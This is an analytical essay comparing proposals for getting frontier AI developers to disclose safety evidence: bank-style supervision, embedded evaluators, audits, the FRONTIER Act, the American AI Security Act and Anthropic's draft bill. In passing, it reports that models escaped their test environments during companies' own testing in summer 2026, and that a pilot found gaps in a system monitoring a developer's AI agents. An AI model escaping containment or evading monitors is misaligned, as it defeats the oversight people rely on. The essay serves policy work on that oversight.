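In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should oversee AI developers much as they oversee banks. Supervisors would have strong powers to gather information, and discretion over how to act on it. They could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels without opening a formal investigation. If they found something worrying, they could give informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. A law would prohibit activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless the developer submitted to supervision.

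Wills thinks this suits AI because fixed rules would soon be out of date and many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Supervisors could start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices, then become stricter if the evidence justified it.

He concedes that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily or become too deferential to companies that pay far better than the government. He also concedes that their remit might keep growing and that the secrets they hold could attract hackers. He replies that the law can limit supervision to the most capable developers and the most serious risks, that the chance to serve the public and make real decisions can attract good staff, and that strong information security is essential. In the abstract of his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he writes that governments should use supervision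 only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal.

Wills expects forthcoming companies to earn lighter oversight. That should increase the evidence they volunteer, but it could reduce the total information supervisors have. Suppose a developer has ten safety findings, volunteers four, and supervisors discover half of the other six, for a total of seven. If the promise of lighter oversight persuades the developer to volunteer six and supervisors then stop looking, the total drops to six. Supervisors would need to keep discovering at least a quarter of the withheld findings to be no worse off. This is a realistic danger, because American environmental regulators did inspect companies less after those companies joined a voluntary programme.

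Bennett proposes a more ambitious version, in which regulators monitor each company continuously and get to know it in depth. He doesn't think they need to work in the company's offices. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Assigning teams of that size to five AI developers would take 75 to 100 supervisors, about twice as many as the AI Office had working on AI safety in June 2026.

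Dedicated supervisors would gradually learn which tests a developer runs and which records it keeps. As with the inspectors who could tell which developers had evidence, this should lead developers to volunteer more evidence, but a developer might also drop some optional tests. The supervisors could prevent that by asking the developer to run those tests, if they have the discretion to do so.

Supervision would still depend on people being willing to talk. Banks ban staff from discussing business on personal messaging accounts so that supervisors can read what they write, but employees can still talk in person. Confidentiality helps, as it does in bank examination, because people might say less to supervisors who published everything. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a supervisor has become too friendly with the company.

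### Evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators could do some of this work without any new law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, recommends that developers start hosting embedded assessments now. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release, which reveals little about how a developer uses and monitors its models internally.

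Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own risk-assessment staff, be present continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Serious problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board if necessary. Reporting unresolved problems to a government is a later step in their plan, partly because it may be hard to arrange while developers host evaluators voluntarily.

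There have been two pilots. In March 2026 one member of METR's staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found gaps. In the second pilot, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to further visits. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, apart from an agreed description of its scope and terms.

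In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised more access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support, which commits them to much less.

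Both companies promised deeper access after the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers, so those powers did not deter them. But the promises also followed a summer of embarrassing incidents and came while Congress was considering new rules, and either could explain them.

Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that refuse to take part. Fewer developers might then host evaluators, or they might allow only shallow access. This is the problem in the earlier two-developer example, where each would host if the other did but neither wanted to go first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises, which may have solved the problem between them, but rivals that stay out could still benefit from appearing to have fewer problems.

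Developers that choose when each assessment happens may also invite evaluators only when they expect good results. Anthropic's promise of ongoing access should largely prevent this, because evaluators will also be present when the company expects bad results.

The paper discusses a clause that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. Whether this helps developers hide bad news depends on what else becomes public. If everyone knows that an assessment took place, readers can take a missing report as a sign of bad news, and unravelling can begin. If the assessment is secret, nobody notices that a report is missing. Requiring evaluators to announce every assessment would therefore achieve much of what a duty to publish would, provided readers are suspicious enough.

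A regulator's access powers could also discourage developers from hosting embedded evaluators, especially ones who ask awkward questions. The evaluators' full findings are new documents, and the Commission could probably request them under Article 91 if it needed them to assess compliance. A developer that hosts evaluators therefore creates evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. The Commission could avoid this problem by following the FDA's practice of not reading drug makers' routine audit reports, but it would then lose the best evidence available.

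The AI Office is now considering how embedded assessments should work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to propose approaches for an online workshop in January 2027. The suggested topics include evaluators' qualifications, how much access they need, what they may publish and when a developer may delay or redact a report. The workshop creates no duty, but if it leads the AI Office to expect embedded assessments from signatories of the EU code, some of what developers now volunteer would become compelled. A fall in volunteered evidence would then partly reflect evidence being relabelled as compelled.

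### Who picks the auditor

Audits are a more formal alternative, in which outsiders check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to detect deception by the company. These levels could make voluntary disclosures more informative, because a developer that named its level would tell readers how thoroughly the auditors were able to check, not just that an audit took place.

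A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes letting developers choose accredited verifiers while also subjecting developers to audits assigned by the government. Developers would also undergo government examination and file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research. The assigned audits should make it riskier to hide evidence from a friendly verifier, and so make the verifier's reports more believable.

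Any of these schemes needs enough competent auditors, and Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified. If a mandate took effect before more were qualified, auditors might check many developers superficially. In the earlier calculations, superficial searches reduced volunteering.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory review

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the order states that this framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

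Developers volunteer everything the government receives this way, so the order can only add to volunteered evidence. A developer that would rather not have its model examined can still decline. The order may even give a developer an easy way to look cooperative, if outsiders hear about the offer but not about the results.

The American AI Security Act would make such a review compulsory. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which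 could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

As with an Article 92 evaluation, a developer couldn't hide a hacking ability from the government by not testing for it. Total information about the listed dangers should therefore rise, even if developers volunteer less about them. Deception isn't among those dangers, so the review would do little to replace any deception tests that developers dropped for fear of having to hand over the results.

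If a developer may release its model when the review misses the deadline, a developer with bad evidence gains by supplying it late or burying it in other material. One with good evidence would rather have a quick answer, so it has reason to volunteer a clear summary. The NSA could learn from that difference if it treated confusing submissions as a bad sign.

The review would also come too late for incidents like those of summer 2026, when models escaped during the companies' own tests. Embedded evaluators or a duty to report incidents would be more likely to catch them.

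### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This bill and the American AI Security Act will both lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends.

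The bill has three tiers, each of which adds duties to the one below:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and send in summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months.
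- "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

The verifiers would have access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. At least every six months, they would have to send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. For the largest companies, this comes close to a compulsory embedded assessment. Verifiers would also have a strong reason to report problems, because they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to correct it.

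The bill's definition of an incident is wider than California's. It includes "loss of control" of a model, even if it causes no injury or damage. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

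It would also punish concealment more heavily. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day a violation continues counts as a new one. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business and legal fees, and that staying silent carries a 10% chance of discovery, which would bring the same loss plus a fine. The fine would have to exceed $180 million for reporting to be cheaper. A single $1 million fine would have almost no effect, but daily fines would pass $180 million after about six months. A developer that expected any discovery to come within weeks would still gain by keeping quiet, unless the reporting channel's confidentiality greatly reduced its losses from reporting.

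The bill prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements in the report published with a new model, but only on subjects the report must cover. If a developer added a voluntary chapter on how well the model manipulates people, the ban wouldn't apply, though other laws might. Readers would therefore have more reason to believe the required parts than the voluntary ones.

The bill's main weakness is how little officials could do with the reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that they would have no power to demand documents or testimony after an incident, and that the bill leaves out the whistleblower protection that was in an earlier draft. Incident reports need to include little beyond the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If a report had gaps like those the Commission found in its incident reports, American officials would have to go through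 the verifiers, which only the largest developers need, or persuade the company to volunteer the answers.

Regulators might also lack the staff to read what they received. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill creates the responsible post in a single line, with no funding or special hiring powers, although the earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for the agency responsible. Developers gain little from making their reports informative if they learn that nobody reads them closely.

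The FRONTIER Act would probably reduce volunteered evidence, mainly because it would require things that developers now offer voluntarily. Total information should still rise for the largest developers, which the verifiers can examine in depth. For smaller developers, the change in total information depends more on whether they obey the 72-hour rule.

The gain would be smaller in states that already have their own rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill is meant to displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois on transparency, audits and incident reports. The main change to California's requirement to report on internal use every three months would be who receives the reports, which would add little to what governments collectively know.

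### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises a Politico report of 16 October. The bill would require developers to test their models, be open about the findings and be evaluated by independent organisations registered with the Department of Commerce. Developers could pay these evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

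Under Anthropic's draft, as Politico describes it, an evaluator that found an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but counts it from when the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent risk. A long assessment could therefore delay the warning under Anthropic's draft.

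A duty on evaluators to report problems to the government affects what a developer's staff tell them. Suppose staff would mention eight out of ten problems in confidence, but only five if evaluators had to report everything, so the government would also hear about five. If the duty covers only imminent catastrophes and one of the ten problems qualifies, staff might still mention eight, but the government would hear about one at most. Evaluators learn more under the narrow duty but the government learns less, so the choice depends partly on whether evaluators can get problems fixed without official help.

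The FRONTIER Act is closer to the broad duty, because the verifiers' regular reports go to the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The proposals side by side

The table presents the proposals as their authors, their sponsors or the press have described them. "Not reported" means the published accounts of a bill or order do not settle the point.

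| Proposal | Who receives the evidence | Is concealment punished? | Is testing required? | Leniency for self-reporters | What stays confidential | Are all rivals covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision (Wills) | Government supervisors | Yes, if it breaks a legal requirement; no amount set | Developers report test results; supervisors can ask for more | Lighter oversight, at supervisors' discretion | Sensitive technical details | All above a threshold, such as computing power |
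| Embedded assessments (Charnock and colleagues) | Evaluators, the developer and, in quarterly reports, the public | No | Evaluators run their own tests | None | Sensitive details, but not unfavourable findings | Only those that agree |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Government agencies | Not reported | No | Not reported | Not reported | Only those that agree |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Not reported | Yes, by the NSA before release | Not reported | Not reported | All developers of covered models |
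| FRONTIER Act | Department of Commerce; participating state attorneys general for incidents; the public for redacted reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Large developers must assess risks; the largest also need outside verifiers | None in the sponsors' summary | Trade secrets, security details and incident reports | Basic duties yes; verifiers only for the largest |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators; Department of Commerce for imminent risks | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Thresholds not reported |

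The leniency column has the fewest entries. Wills's supervisors could go easier on a forthcoming company, but companies can't rely on that discretion as American pilots can rely on the rules protecting reports to NASA. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* makes a similar comparison with aviation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an incident report might reveal that a developer had broken its own safety framework, a violation that carries a separate daily penalty. A promise to waive that penalty for prompt reports would probably increase reporting with little downside, as long as it didn't cover deliberate violations.

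Developers may also care about who can act on the evidence. In June 2026, according to CNA, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although Congress had passed no AI law. A developer in that position can't easily predict what will happen if it tells one agency about a danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, which the developer could challenge in court. Anthropic's draft would require officials to go through a judge instead, and would bar other agencies from suspending models. Both proposals could make developers more willing to disclose dangers, because they would know the worst that could happen if they did.

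But the FRONTIER Act partly undoes this by sending incident reports to any state attorney general who asks to take part. Each attorney general could sue the developer for penalties, unless the federal government was already suing over the same violation. A developer might be much less comfortable reporting a near miss to prosecutors in twenty states than to one office in Washington.

AI companies may support compulsory rules partly because the rules would also bind their rivals. In September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, its first support for a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It had already promised to host evaluators, so a mandate would require relatively little more of it and would expose its largest competitors to the same scrutiny. It might also have preferred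 one federal law to several state ones. Developers could support a mandate for either reason and still volunteer nothing beyond what it required.
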